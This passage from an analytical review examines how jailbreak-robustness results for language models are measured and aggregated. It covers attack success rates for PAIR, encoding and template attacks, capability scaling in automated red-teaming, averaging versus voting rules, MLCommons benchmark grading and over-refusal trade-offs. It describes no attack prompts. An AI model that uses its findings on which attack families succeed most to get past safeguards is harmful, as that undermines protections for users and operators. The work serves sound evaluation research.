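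Zhang and colleagues mean that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses others. They don't find the same consistency across languages. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, while 22 configurations, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones, failed most in English. The team's formula therefore gives each model a separate adjustment for every language. So even in this study, one number per model isn't enough when the form of the request varies, as it does in translation.

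Their simulations also show that noise can hide a single trait. When they generated responses from one known trait, that trait accounted for only 24% of the variation with one response per prompt, but 73% with ten. Finding that the largest factor explains little of the variation therefore doesn't prove that there are several traits.

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used prompts much closer to real jailbreaks. They sent 79 models the final messages from 2,622 multi-turn attacks, each as a single prompt. A Rasch model fitted to 50 of the models estimated the overall success rate on each of the other 29 from just five prompts, with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding a measure of how similarly the models worded their responses reduced the error to 10.8 points.

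Responses to any one category of prompt also helped predict success rates in the other categories, and responses to harmless prompts predicted them about as well as responses to the median harmful category. This is good evidence for a general disposition behind average vulnerability. It is weaker evidence about different attacks, because all the prompts came from one collection of conversational attacks. The gain from comparing wording does not prove that there is a second trait, because the text of a response contains more information than a pass or a fail, and this helps most when there are only five responses.

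*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model an overall ability score and also places every model and item on a two-dimensional map. A model is more likely to pass items near its own position, so the map shows where the overall score predicts a model's results poorly.

### Capability as the common factor

If a single trait explains jailbreak robustness, general capability is an obvious candidate, because a more capable model may be better at recognizing what a user actually wants. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They ran four automated attacks in which one language model writes persuasive prompts for another. They tried each attack on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 tries per goal, and kept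 the highest success rate for each pair. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. For each target, the team related success to the capability gap, which is the log-odds of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the log-odds of the target's. Their median line across targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

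On this line, an attacker succeeds on 31% of goals when it is as capable as its target, and on about 7% when it scores 62% on MMLU-Pro and the target scores 82%. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the target's capability as the ability and the attacker's capability as the difficulty of the test. If the formula held exactly for every target, a general knowledge test would be enough to rank models by robustness.

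A target's capability doesn't fully predict its robustness. Among the 29 targets, four early Llama models were far more robust than their capability predicted. The team attributes this to the models' safety training and excluded them when fitting the relation between capability and vulnerability. Among the other 25 targets, capability explained 83% of the variance in vulnerability. Later Llama 3 models followed the general pattern but took stronger attackers to jailbreak than Qwen2.5 models did. The amount and type of safety training therefore matter as well as capability, but developers rarely publish enough about safety training for anyone to measure it.

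The ranking of the attacks also depended on the target. Two of the four, including the only multi-turn one, did better than the others on the more robust targets but worse overall. This happened even though all four try to persuade the target in ordinary language. Capability seems to have the opposite effect on encodings, which Chu and colleagues suggest weaker models often can't read. If capability were the single trait, encodings would need a negative discrimination, meaning that models with more of the trait would resist them less, and most one-trait fits rule that out.

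Later work supports the relation more clearly for attackers than for targets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) still describes more capable models as better attackers, although it studies prompt injection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for agents and found one component that accounted for 48.7% of the variation. On that component, general-ability scores and safety on the AgentHarm benchmark had opposite signs. When the analysis used only rankings, the share fell to 40.8%, and a comparison with random tables of the same size supported no common factor. The study therefore does not infer a latent safety trait.

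### Identical training, different weaknesses

Chang and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on how much a model's weaknesses depend on chance. Their 150 small models came from 75 pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from a large body of text. The three runs on each dataset, or "data recipe", differed only in random seed, which set the model's starting values and the order of the text. Each run produced two models that differed only in the order of their post-training examples, which teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

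The team sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. They calculated each prompt's non-refusal rate, the share of coherent responses that were not refusals. They measured how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses. HarmBench supplied 1,212 of the prompts, which combined 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. The team used these to test whether a template with a higher non-refusal rate than another on one model also had a higher rate on a second model.

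| What the two models have in common | Mean correlation of non-refusal rates | Same best template | Leads of 10–20 points that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 27% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 26.6% |

Models from the same run had almost the same weaknesses, even when their post-training was ordered differently. A new run on the same data changed the weaknesses considerably, and also changing the data made little further difference. This held for all 25 recipes.

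The team twice repeated a run with its original seed, but the correlation between models from repeated runs was still only 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 within one run. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations apparently changed the course of training.

These correlations measure whether the same prompts work on different models, so a high correlation does not by itself support a single trait. Even models that shared only their post-training had a correlation of 0.779, largely because prompts differ in difficulty. Some templates are strong against every model, and some requests are easy to refuse. If a single trait explained the results, two equally robust models would also have the same expected non-refusal rate on every prompt. But these models had weaknesses that one number could not describe. Non-refusal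 rates on 50 random prompts were enough to match a model to its pretraining run among all 75 in 98% of trials.

Some models' weaknesses against certain templates also did not fully explain the differences. On the HarmBench prompts, sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.210. Removing each model's average response to every template and every request raised this increase to 0.525. Much of the difference between runs therefore lay in particular combinations of template and request.

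When different templates work better on different models, the ranking of the models can depend on the template. Suppose two models have the same average robustness over two templates, but template X works better than template Y on the first model and worse than Y on the second. The first model must then be less robust than the second under X and more robust under Y. Two models with similar averages can therefore swap ranks when the tester changes templates, even if their developer trained them in exactly the same way.

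The data recipe had little effect on which prompts worked, but it accounted for about half of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse. The pretraining run accounted for another 32%, and the ordering of the post-training data for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. Still, a developer's choices seem to affect a model's average vulnerability much more than they affect which prompts work on it.

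Still, one model is a poor guide to those choices. In 23.4% of the team's comparisons between two recipes, using a single model from each gave the opposite order from using all six. As an estimate of its recipe's robustness, a single model's average had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs for each recipe reduced the error to 1.99 points. The extra runs matter for claims about a developer's methods, but not for choosing between two finished models.

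The judge also often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. The main result held when two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models, although the advantage of sharing a run fell from 0.203 to 0.156 on those responses. These rates don't measure success at getting harmful help, because a response that doesn't refuse may still be useless to an attacker.

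The largest models in the experiment had one billion parameters, and all came from one family with the same basic design. Replacing the safety data on one recipe hardly changed the result, but commercial developers use far more safety training and often add filters that stop a prompt before the model answers. Either could make separate runs more alike by fixing the same weaknesses in each. On one recipe, the advantage of sharing a run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These sizes cover too narrow a range to show a trend. Testing larger models would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained ten models of seven billion parameters with different seeds, and each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

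## Averages and the weight given to each attack

If robustness depends on several traits, someone has to decide how to combine results from different attacks into a single ranking. Most publishers use an average. Deniz and colleagues average each model's three jailbreak scores, and Maple and colleagues grade each model on its rate of unsafe responses over eleven attacks.

Averages use every result, limit the influence of any one attack, and never put a model below one that it dominates. They also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a model's average doesn't depend on the other models in the list. But every average reflects a judgment about how much weight each attack should get, and the ranking can depend on those weights.

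### What an average assumes

*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that averaging scores from different tests assumes that the scores are in comparable units and that a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. For jailbreaks, averaging assumes that a point of attack success rate (ASR) means the same on every attack and that each attack deserves its weight. Under equal weights, a model whose ASR falls by 10 points on encoding attacks and rises by 10 on adaptive rewriting is rated as robust as before.

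An obvious reply is that success rates are all probabilities, so they already share a scale. This is true, and it gives the average a clear meaning in one situation. Suppose an attacker picks a goal at random and uses attack j with probability w_j. The chance that model i gives a harmful answer is then

Σ w_j × ASR(i, j), summed over all attacks j.

If all harmful answers matter equally, each attack's weight in the average should match how often attackers use it. Equal weights would be right if attackers used every attack in the test equally often, which is unlikely. Attackers can also switch to whatever works on a particular model, so the right weights may differ between models.

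Equal differences in ASR are also not always equally important, even though they share a unit. Cutting an ASR from 3% to 0% stops an attack completely, while cutting it from 62% to 59% barely hinders attackers. Both changes lower the arithmetic mean by the same amount.

Even when all attacks have equal weight, those whose scores vary more between models have more influence on the ranking. Among the nine models in the aiXamine table, the standard deviation of the scores is 31 points for PAIR (adaptive rewriting), 15 for Cipher (encodings) and 10 for Jailbroken (templates), so PAIR contributes most to the differences between the averages. A tester could divide each score by the standard deviation for that attack, which would move Gemini 3 above Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o above DeepSeek-R1. But the standard deviations depend on which models are in the table, so adding a model could change the order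 of two others.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

Computer scientists argued in the 1980s about the similar problem of summarizing a computer's speed on several programs in one number. They often divided each result by that of a reference machine and took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that this method leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers.

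The nine-model table shows what can go wrong with averaged ratios. If Claude-4.5 is the reference, GPT-5's three success rates average 11.8 times the reference rates and Grok 4's average 9.4 times, so Grok 4 looks more robust. If Grok 3 is the reference, the averages are 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.29 for Grok 4, and the order reverses. Geometric means avoid this because the reference cancels out. Writing G for the geometric mean, f for a model's success rates and r for the reference's,

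G(f₁/r₁, f₂/r₂, f₃/r₃) = G(f₁, f₂, f₃) ÷ G(r₁, r₂, r₃).

The divisor is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. But the geometric mean can still give a different order from the arithmetic mean, as it does here:

| Model | Arithmetic mean ASR (%) | Place | Geometric mean ASR (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 2 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 21.9 | 3 | 5.4 | 4 |
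| Grok 4 | 26.8 | 4 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Claude-3.5 | 29.5 | 5 | 11.60 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 | 29.7 | 6 | 11.62 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.2 | 7 | 38.8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 8 | 37.5 | 7 |
| Grok 3 | 52.6 | 9 | 43.7 | 9 |

Grok 4 rises from fourth to second under the geometric mean because that mean depends on the ratios between success rates. PAIR and Jailbroken each succeed about three times as often against Grok 4 as against GPT-5. Cipher succeeds about eleven times as often against GPT-5 (3.20% versus 0.28%), which outweighs the other two ratios combined. The result is hard to defend in absolute terms, because if an attacker sent 100 requests under each attack, GPT-5 would answer about 29 of the 300 and Grok 4 about 81.

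Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected to Fleming and Wallace that the geometric mean gives the same order whatever the reference but is "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a computer takes to do its work. In one example, the first program has 60% of the weight and the second 40%. Processor X takes 20 units of time on the first program and 40 on the second, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted arithmetic means are 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower, but the weighted geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, which make Y look faster. Smith recommended weighting the programs by the real workload, adding up the times, and dividing by a reference only at the end.

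Smith also showed that an arithmetic mean can mislead if it averages the wrong quantity. One computer finishes two programs of equal size in 1 second and 1,000 seconds, and another takes 20 seconds for each. The first has ten times the average speed but takes 25 times as long to finish both. Arithmetic means of jailbreak results don't have this problem, because a robustness score is 100 minus the ASR, so averaging either one always gives the same order. With geometric means, the order can change. If one takes the geometric mean of the robustness scores instead of the success rates, GPT-5 returns to second place, Claude-3.5 overtakes Grok 4, and Grok 3 gets zero because it scored zero on PAIR.

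Using ratios can still make sense when attackers can try many times. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability, an attacker would need about 31 attempts on average at a success rate of 3.2% and about 357 at 0.28%. But the geometric mean, which depends on ratios, is very sensitive to small rates. Grok 4 would lose second place if its ASR under Cipher were 0.4% instead of 0.28%. A model with no failures under one attack would have a geometric mean of zero and share first place, however often it failed under the others.

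Rofin and colleagues ranked systems by arithmetic mean and by geometric mean on two ordinary language benchmarks, GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. On each benchmark, both rankings had the same top seven systems, out of 30 on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE. Over the full lists, however, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE.

### Duplicated attacks

Grok 4 leads Claude-3.5 by 2.6 points when the three attacks have equal weights. It is 28.17 points ahead on Cipher, 18.00 behind on PAIR and 2.30 behind on Jailbroken. If PAIR has weight w and the other two split the rest equally, Grok 4's lead is

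−18.00w + (28.17 − 2.30) × (1 − w) ÷ 2.

This reaches zero when w is about 0.42, so Claude-3.5 ranks higher if PAIR has more than 42% of the weight.

A tester could cross that threshold unintentionally by adding a near-copy of PAIR as a fourth test and averaging all four equally. Adaptive rewriting would then have half the weight, and if the models scored the same on both versions, Claude-3.5 would lead by 63.2 to 60.6. Any fourth test on which Claude-3.5 leads by at least 8 points would also reverse the order. Adding a second copy of Cipher instead would put Gemini 3 above Claude-3.5 and GPT-4o above DeepSeek-R1, while a second copy of Jailbroken would not reorder any of the nine models.

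*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) argues that adding redundant copies of a test should not change a ranking, which rules out equal-weight averages. It proposes Nash averaging, which takes the weights from an imaginary game between two players. One picks a model and wants a high score, and the other picks a test and wants a low one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the probabilities with which the second player picks each test become the weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. An exact copy of a test then shares the original's weight.

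On the nine-model table, Nash averaging gives all the weight to PAIR, so the other two attacks have no effect on the ranking. Claude-4.5 has the highest score in every column, so the first player always picks it. Its lowest score is on PAIR, so the second player always picks PAIR.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that Nash averaging may judge systems on only a few tests even when plenty of data is available. It also objects that ignoring copies of a test leaves no way to give important tests more weight. For example, a benchmark might include three versions of an attack because attackers use it often. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) defends ignoring copies because it lets testers include all the data they have without first deciding which tests overlap.

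Real attacks are rarely exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that guarantees about exact copies can fail when a copy differs slightly from the original. In the nine-model table, a new version of PAIR that lowered Claude-4.5's score from 96 to 95 would take all the weight from the original. Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead measure the distance between tests and make nearby tests share weight.

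Sharing weight fairly among similar attacks is difficult. Suppose a benchmark has one encoding attack and one template attack, each with half the weight. If the template attack is replaced by two nearly identical versions, each should get a quarter. If one of those is then replaced by two near-copies, each of the new copies should get an eighth. The three nearly identical template attacks now have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, although treating them equally would give each 1/6. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that no rule can both treat near-copies alike and always preserve their combined weight in this way. They instead construct rules that meet a weaker condition, that adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of tests very different from it.

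Their method lets the tester choose how to measure the distance between attacks, and for jailbreaks this choice can determine how the models rank. PAIR and Jailbroken work very differently, so a distance based on method would place them far apart. But they produce more similar rankings of the nine models than any other pair of attacks in the table, so a distance based on results would place them close together. If the two shared half the weight and Cipher had the other half, Gemini 3 would again overtake Claude-3.5, and GPT-4o would overtake DeepSeek-R1.

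Rofin and colleagues offer the simpler option of sorting the tests into groups, giving each group the same total weight and dividing that weight equally among its tests. This prevents one type of attack from dominating the average just because researchers have published many versions of it. But the weights depend on how the tester classifies attacks, and researchers have not agreed on a classification.

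### Weights for different users

When Deniz and colleagues reranked their fifteen best models under six profiles of user priorities, an average of 27% of model pairs changed order from one profile to another. Jailbreak robustness was only one of the nine groups of tests that they reweighted. The healthcare profile stresses factual accuracy, privacy and safety, for example, and the code assistant profile stresses secure code and resistance to attacks. These are the places of four models among the best fifteen:

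| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |

GPT-4o moved the most, because it has the highest privacy score of any model (91.1) but a jailbreak score of only 51.4.

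The broad tiers were more stable. The team drew 10,000 random sets of weights and compared each resulting ranking of all the models with the equal-weight ranking. Kendall's tau averaged 0.775. One of the top four models under equal weights ranked first in 82% of the draws, although eight different models ranked first at least once. On average, only 67% of the equal-weight top five stayed in the top five.

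These nine groups differ from one another more than jailbreak attacks do. They include factual accuracy, fairness and privacy, the last of which has little correlation with most of the other groups. The 27% figure therefore probably overstates how much a ranking would change if a tester reweighted only the attacks.

As a rough comparison using the nine-model table, if every set of weights on PAIR, Jailbroken and Cipher is equally likely, the resulting ranking has an average tau of about 0.88 with the equal-weight ranking. Almost nine-tenths of the disagreement comes from five pairs of models: Claude-3.5 with Grok 4, Claude-3.5 with Gemini 3, and the three pairs among DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok 3. The choice of weights hardly affects the top three places but matters a great deal to a buyer choosing between Grok 4 and Claude-3.5.

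### Refusing harmless requests

A program that refused everything would be useless, but it would score 100 against every attack, so its average would be 100 however the attacks were weighted. Maple and colleagues describe a system that does nothing as vacuously safe.

Across the aiXamine data, jailbreak robustness correlated at −0.39 (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20) with the over-refusal score, which is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests. More robust models tend to refuse more harmless requests, but the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variance. The next table shows how much models differ. OR-Bench, one of the four tests in the over-refusal score, uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

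| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal score | OR-Bench alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91.9 | 72.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 65.9 |
| Claude-3.5 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 20.3 |
| Grok 3 | 47.4 | 94.4 | 98.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B and Claude-4.5 are only a point apart on jailbreaks, but Claude-4.5 scores almost twice as high on OR-Bench. Claude-4.5 also does better than Claude-3.5 on all three measures. Deniz and colleagues describe the correlation as a "safety tax" that makes models less useful as they become safer. But they compared different models at one time, so their data don't show that making a particular model more robust must make it refuse more harmless requests.

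One could add over-refusal to the average as another column, as Deniz and colleagues do for their overall score. A model that refused everything would then lose points, but a model could also make up for answering harmful requests by answering more harmless ones. Reporting the two scores separately avoids having to decide how many harmless answers offset a harmful one.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

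The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 is more carefully designed than most jailbreak averages, so its remaining problems are informative. Maple and colleagues chose open models by downloads in the previous month, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. Two of the ten they selected became unavailable, leaving three smaller models (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7).

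The team took twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and later dropped one from the results because the judge could not score it properly. For each attack, they compared documented settings on three development models and kept the ones that succeeded most often. One of those three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the models tested, and it had helped write the prompts for one attack.

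The benchmark averages ASR over eleven equally weighted attacks, so the effect of that overlap is easy to bound. If a model's average is R, removing the affected attack lowers it most when that attack succeeded every time. The average over the other ten is then (11R − 1) ÷ 10. The drop is therefore at most (1 − R) ÷ 10, which is 6 percentage points if R is 40%. Maple and colleagues calculate that this could not change the model's grade.

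They compared responses to the same goals with and without an attack. NVR is the non-violating response rate, the share of responses that the judge finds acceptable, and the Resilience Gap is

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack).

Overall, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on unaltered requests to 18.65% under attack, but hardly any of the models had a gap near this 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Each model's baseline comes from only 264 responses, so a baseline rate of 11% would have a standard error of about 2 points.

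The mix of attacks also affects the overall rate. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrapper and schema attacks, which put the request inside a structured format, did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encodings and direct override patterns, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. For the same models and goals, the overall rate would be about 34% if a benchmark used only the first two categories and about 13% if it used only the other four.

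MLCommons released the first version of the benchmark in October 2025. Its average gap for text was 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in the later version. The models, goals, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions, so the drop isn't evidence that models have improved.

### Errors and grades

When Maple and colleagues checked the benchmark's automated judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The team chose this judge to miss fewer unsafe responses, even though it raised more false alarms. The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with an agreement of 0.88 on the final verdict, but a single person labelled most of the rest.

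These error rates can't simply be used to correct the benchmark's results, because the judge's error rates on the benchmark itself are unknown. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's safe responses as unsafe, the measured rate of unsafe responses would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, probably because the labelled responses were unusually hard to judge.

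Each model's grade is based on its rate of unsafe responses divided by that of a fixed reference, the smaller model with the second-best baseline result. This division is meant to reduce the effect of judging errors. A ratio of up to 0.5 is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". A model with a rate of 0.1% or less gets "Excellent" regardless of the reference. The division comes after averaging, as Smith recommended, so the choice of reference can change the grades but not the order of the underlying rates.

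If the judge misses the same share of unsafe responses from every model, dividing by a reference cancels the error. False alarms don't cancel, because they add to both rates and push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the true rates are 5% for a model and 20% for the reference, a ratio of 0.25. If the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates are 13.7% and 24.7%, a ratio of 0.55. The model's grade falls from "Very Good" to "Good", even though the judge has the same error rates on both models.

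### Unsafe responses under attack and the loss from attack

The Resilience Gap answers a different question from the rate under attack. A model that always refuses has a gap of zero, and so does one that always answers. The published results by type of harm, pooled over all eight models, show how little the two measures have in common:

| Type of harm | Gap (points) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Unsafe without attack (%) |
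|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 16.67 | 1.56 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 17.85 | 3.65 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 20.45 | 8.85 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 16.87 | 7.29 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 14.78 | 5.21 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 22.66 | 14.06 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 19.74 | 11.46 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 21.79 | 17.71 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 20.60 | 17.71 |
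| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 16.05 | 14.06 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 17.67 | 20.31 |

Violent crimes have the largest gap but the third-lowest rate under attack. Across the eleven types, Kendall's tau between the gap and the rate under attack is −0.09, so the two rankings are almost unrelated. The gap depends heavily on the baseline, because attacks have more refusals to overcome when models normally refuse a request. The baselines also come from small samples. With 24 goals and eight models, the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three responses out of 192.

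The same problem arises when ranking models. In the ForesightSafety Bench results from Tong and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash has a gap of −1.60 percentage points (3.33% to 1.73%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 has a gap of 0.07 points (0.00% to 0.07%). Ranking by gap makes Gemini 3 Flash the more robust model, even though attacks succeeded about 25 times as often against it.

A buyer who wants to know how often attacks will succeed should use the rate under attack, which is what MLCommons grades. The gap is more useful to a developer checking whether a model's ordinary safeguards still work when someone disguises the request.

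### Training on known attacks

A negative gap is unexpected because attacks are meant to make a model less safe. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't tell from their results which ones apply. The model may fail to understand the altered request, the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer, or the model may recognize the attack and refuse because of it.

If a developer trains a model to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks, an average over those jailbreaks measures how well that training worked, but it may be a poor guide to the model's robustness against new attacks. Suppose model X has an ASR of 30% on every attack, and its developer then trains it on ten public ones until their ASR falls to 2%. Model Y has an ASR of 15% on every attack. X now does better than Y on the public attacks, but on new attacks that the training didn't affect, X's ASR is still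 30%, twice Y's. Adding more public attacks to the average would not reveal this difference if X's developer had trained on those too.

Deniz and colleagues think something like this is already common and call it "behavioral overfitting". They infer it from how unevenly models perform across categories of attack. This evidence is suggestive, but performance could also be uneven because some attacks are stronger than others. A direct test would compare familiar attacks with new ones of the same type and similar strength. Maple and colleagues suggest another test, which separates refusals caused by the jailbreak from refusals caused by the harmful request inside it. A model that answers a harmless question normally but refuses it inside a known jailbreak template is reacting to the template.

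Such refusals still have some value. Real attackers use well-known jailbreaks, and few people with harmless questions do, so Maple and colleagues expect that blocking these prompts may improve resilience while interfering little with useful work. However, success against familiar attacks is not evidence of equal success against unfamiliar ones.

This is one reason MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. If it published them, developers could train on the exact prompts and raise their scores without making their models more robust in general. Publishing the prompts would also make misuse easier, and MLCommons could not take them back. It also withholds the judge's component models and instructions so that developers can't tune their models to get favorable judgments.

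Keeping the attacks secret offers only partial protection, because most of them come from public sources and developers can train on the same methods without knowing which ones the benchmark uses. Secrecy also makes the average harder to check, since readers can't tell whether two of the eleven attacks are near-copies or recalculate the ranking with weights that suit their use. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized auditors and researchers, and one of its member organizations has reviewed the implementation of the attacks.

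## Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Averaging scores treats a point on one attack as worth a fixed number of points on another. Voting rules avoid this by using only the order of the models under each attack. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election, with the models as candidates and the tests as voters. They call a benchmark cardinal if it combines scores and ordinal if it combines rankings. In an ordinal jailbreak benchmark, each attack would be one ballot ranking the models from most to least robust.

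Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published its most famous result, a proof that no voting rule can meet five reasonable conditions at once. Anyone who ranks models by treating attacks as voters has to give up one of the five, but some of them matter less for attacks than for people.

### Three voting rules

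Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. Model A beats model B if A ranks above B under more attacks than it ranks below B.

The Borda count gives a model points for its place under each attack. With n models, first place earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place nothing. Many leaderboards use the mean win rate, which is the average share of the other models that a model beats. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the two methods give the same order when there are no ties. Ranking models by the sum of their places, lowest first, also gives this order.

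Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking of the models that has the fewest disagreements with the attacks, counting one disagreement each time an attack puts a pair of models in the opposite order. If there are no ties, this ranking also has the highest average Kendall's tau with the attacks' rankings. Nine models have 362,880 possible rankings, and the number grows very quickly as models are added. Rofin and colleagues left the rule out of their set of voting procedures because finding its winner is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large table.

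The next table applies the first two rules to the nine aiXamine models and compares them with the average score.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Sum of places | Place by majority | Place by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
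| Gemini 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 24 | 9 | 9 |

Pairwise majority gives a complete order here, and Kemeny's rule gives the same one. That order disagrees with one attack on each of the 11 pairs that dominance left unranked and with none on the other 25, for a total of 11 disagreements out of a possible 3 × 36 = 108. No other ranking can have fewer, because any pair it reversed would disagree with at least two attacks. The ranking by average score has 14 disagreements.

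The majority order and the order by average differ on three pairs of models, so tau between them is 0.83. For example, the majority order puts Grok 4.1 above GPT-5 because Grok 4.1 leads on two attacks, by about 0.3 points each, while GPT-5 leads on PAIR by 37 points.

The choice of rule can matter much more on longer lists of closely matched systems. Rofin and colleagues found that the Borda count and the arithmetic mean agreed on the top seven systems on the GLUE language benchmark, but tau between the two full rankings was only 0.41. On SuperGLUE it was 0.24.

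Majority vote and the Borda count disagree on whether Grok 4 or Claude-3.5 is more robust. Claude-3.5 wins the majority vote because it is more robust against both PAIR and Jailbroken. The Borda count puts Grok 4 ahead because its places add up to 12, which is lower than Claude-3.5's 13. Claude-3.5 is two places higher on each of the attacks it wins, but Grok 4 is five places higher on Cipher.

Claude-3.5's own position, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 account for three of those five places. Gemini 3 and Grok 3, which both score between Claude-3.5 and Grok 4 on Cipher, account for the other two. Removing Gemini 3 and Grok 3 from the list lowers Claude-3.5's sum to 11 and leaves Grok 4's at 12, so their order reverses even though neither model's scores have changed.

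### A cycle among three attacks

The majority votes produce a consistent ranking of the nine models in the table, but not after we add GPT-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from Deniz and colleagues' results. The next table shows how GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 rank under each attack, with robustness scores in brackets.

| Attack | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-5 (75.00) | GPT-oss-20B (72.00) | Grok 4.1 (38.00) |
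| Jailbroken | GPT-oss-20B (99.64) | Grok 4.1 (99.10) | GPT-5 (98.82) |
| Cipher | Grok 4.1 (97.12) | GPT-5 (96.80) | GPT-oss-20B (91.37) |

GPT-5 beats GPT-oss-20B by two votes to one, GPT-oss-20B beats Grok 4.1 by two to one, and Grok 4.1 beats GPT-5 by two to one. Whichever model a publisher puts first, two of the three attacks rank another model above it. The majority results form a cycle even though each attack gives a consistent order. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

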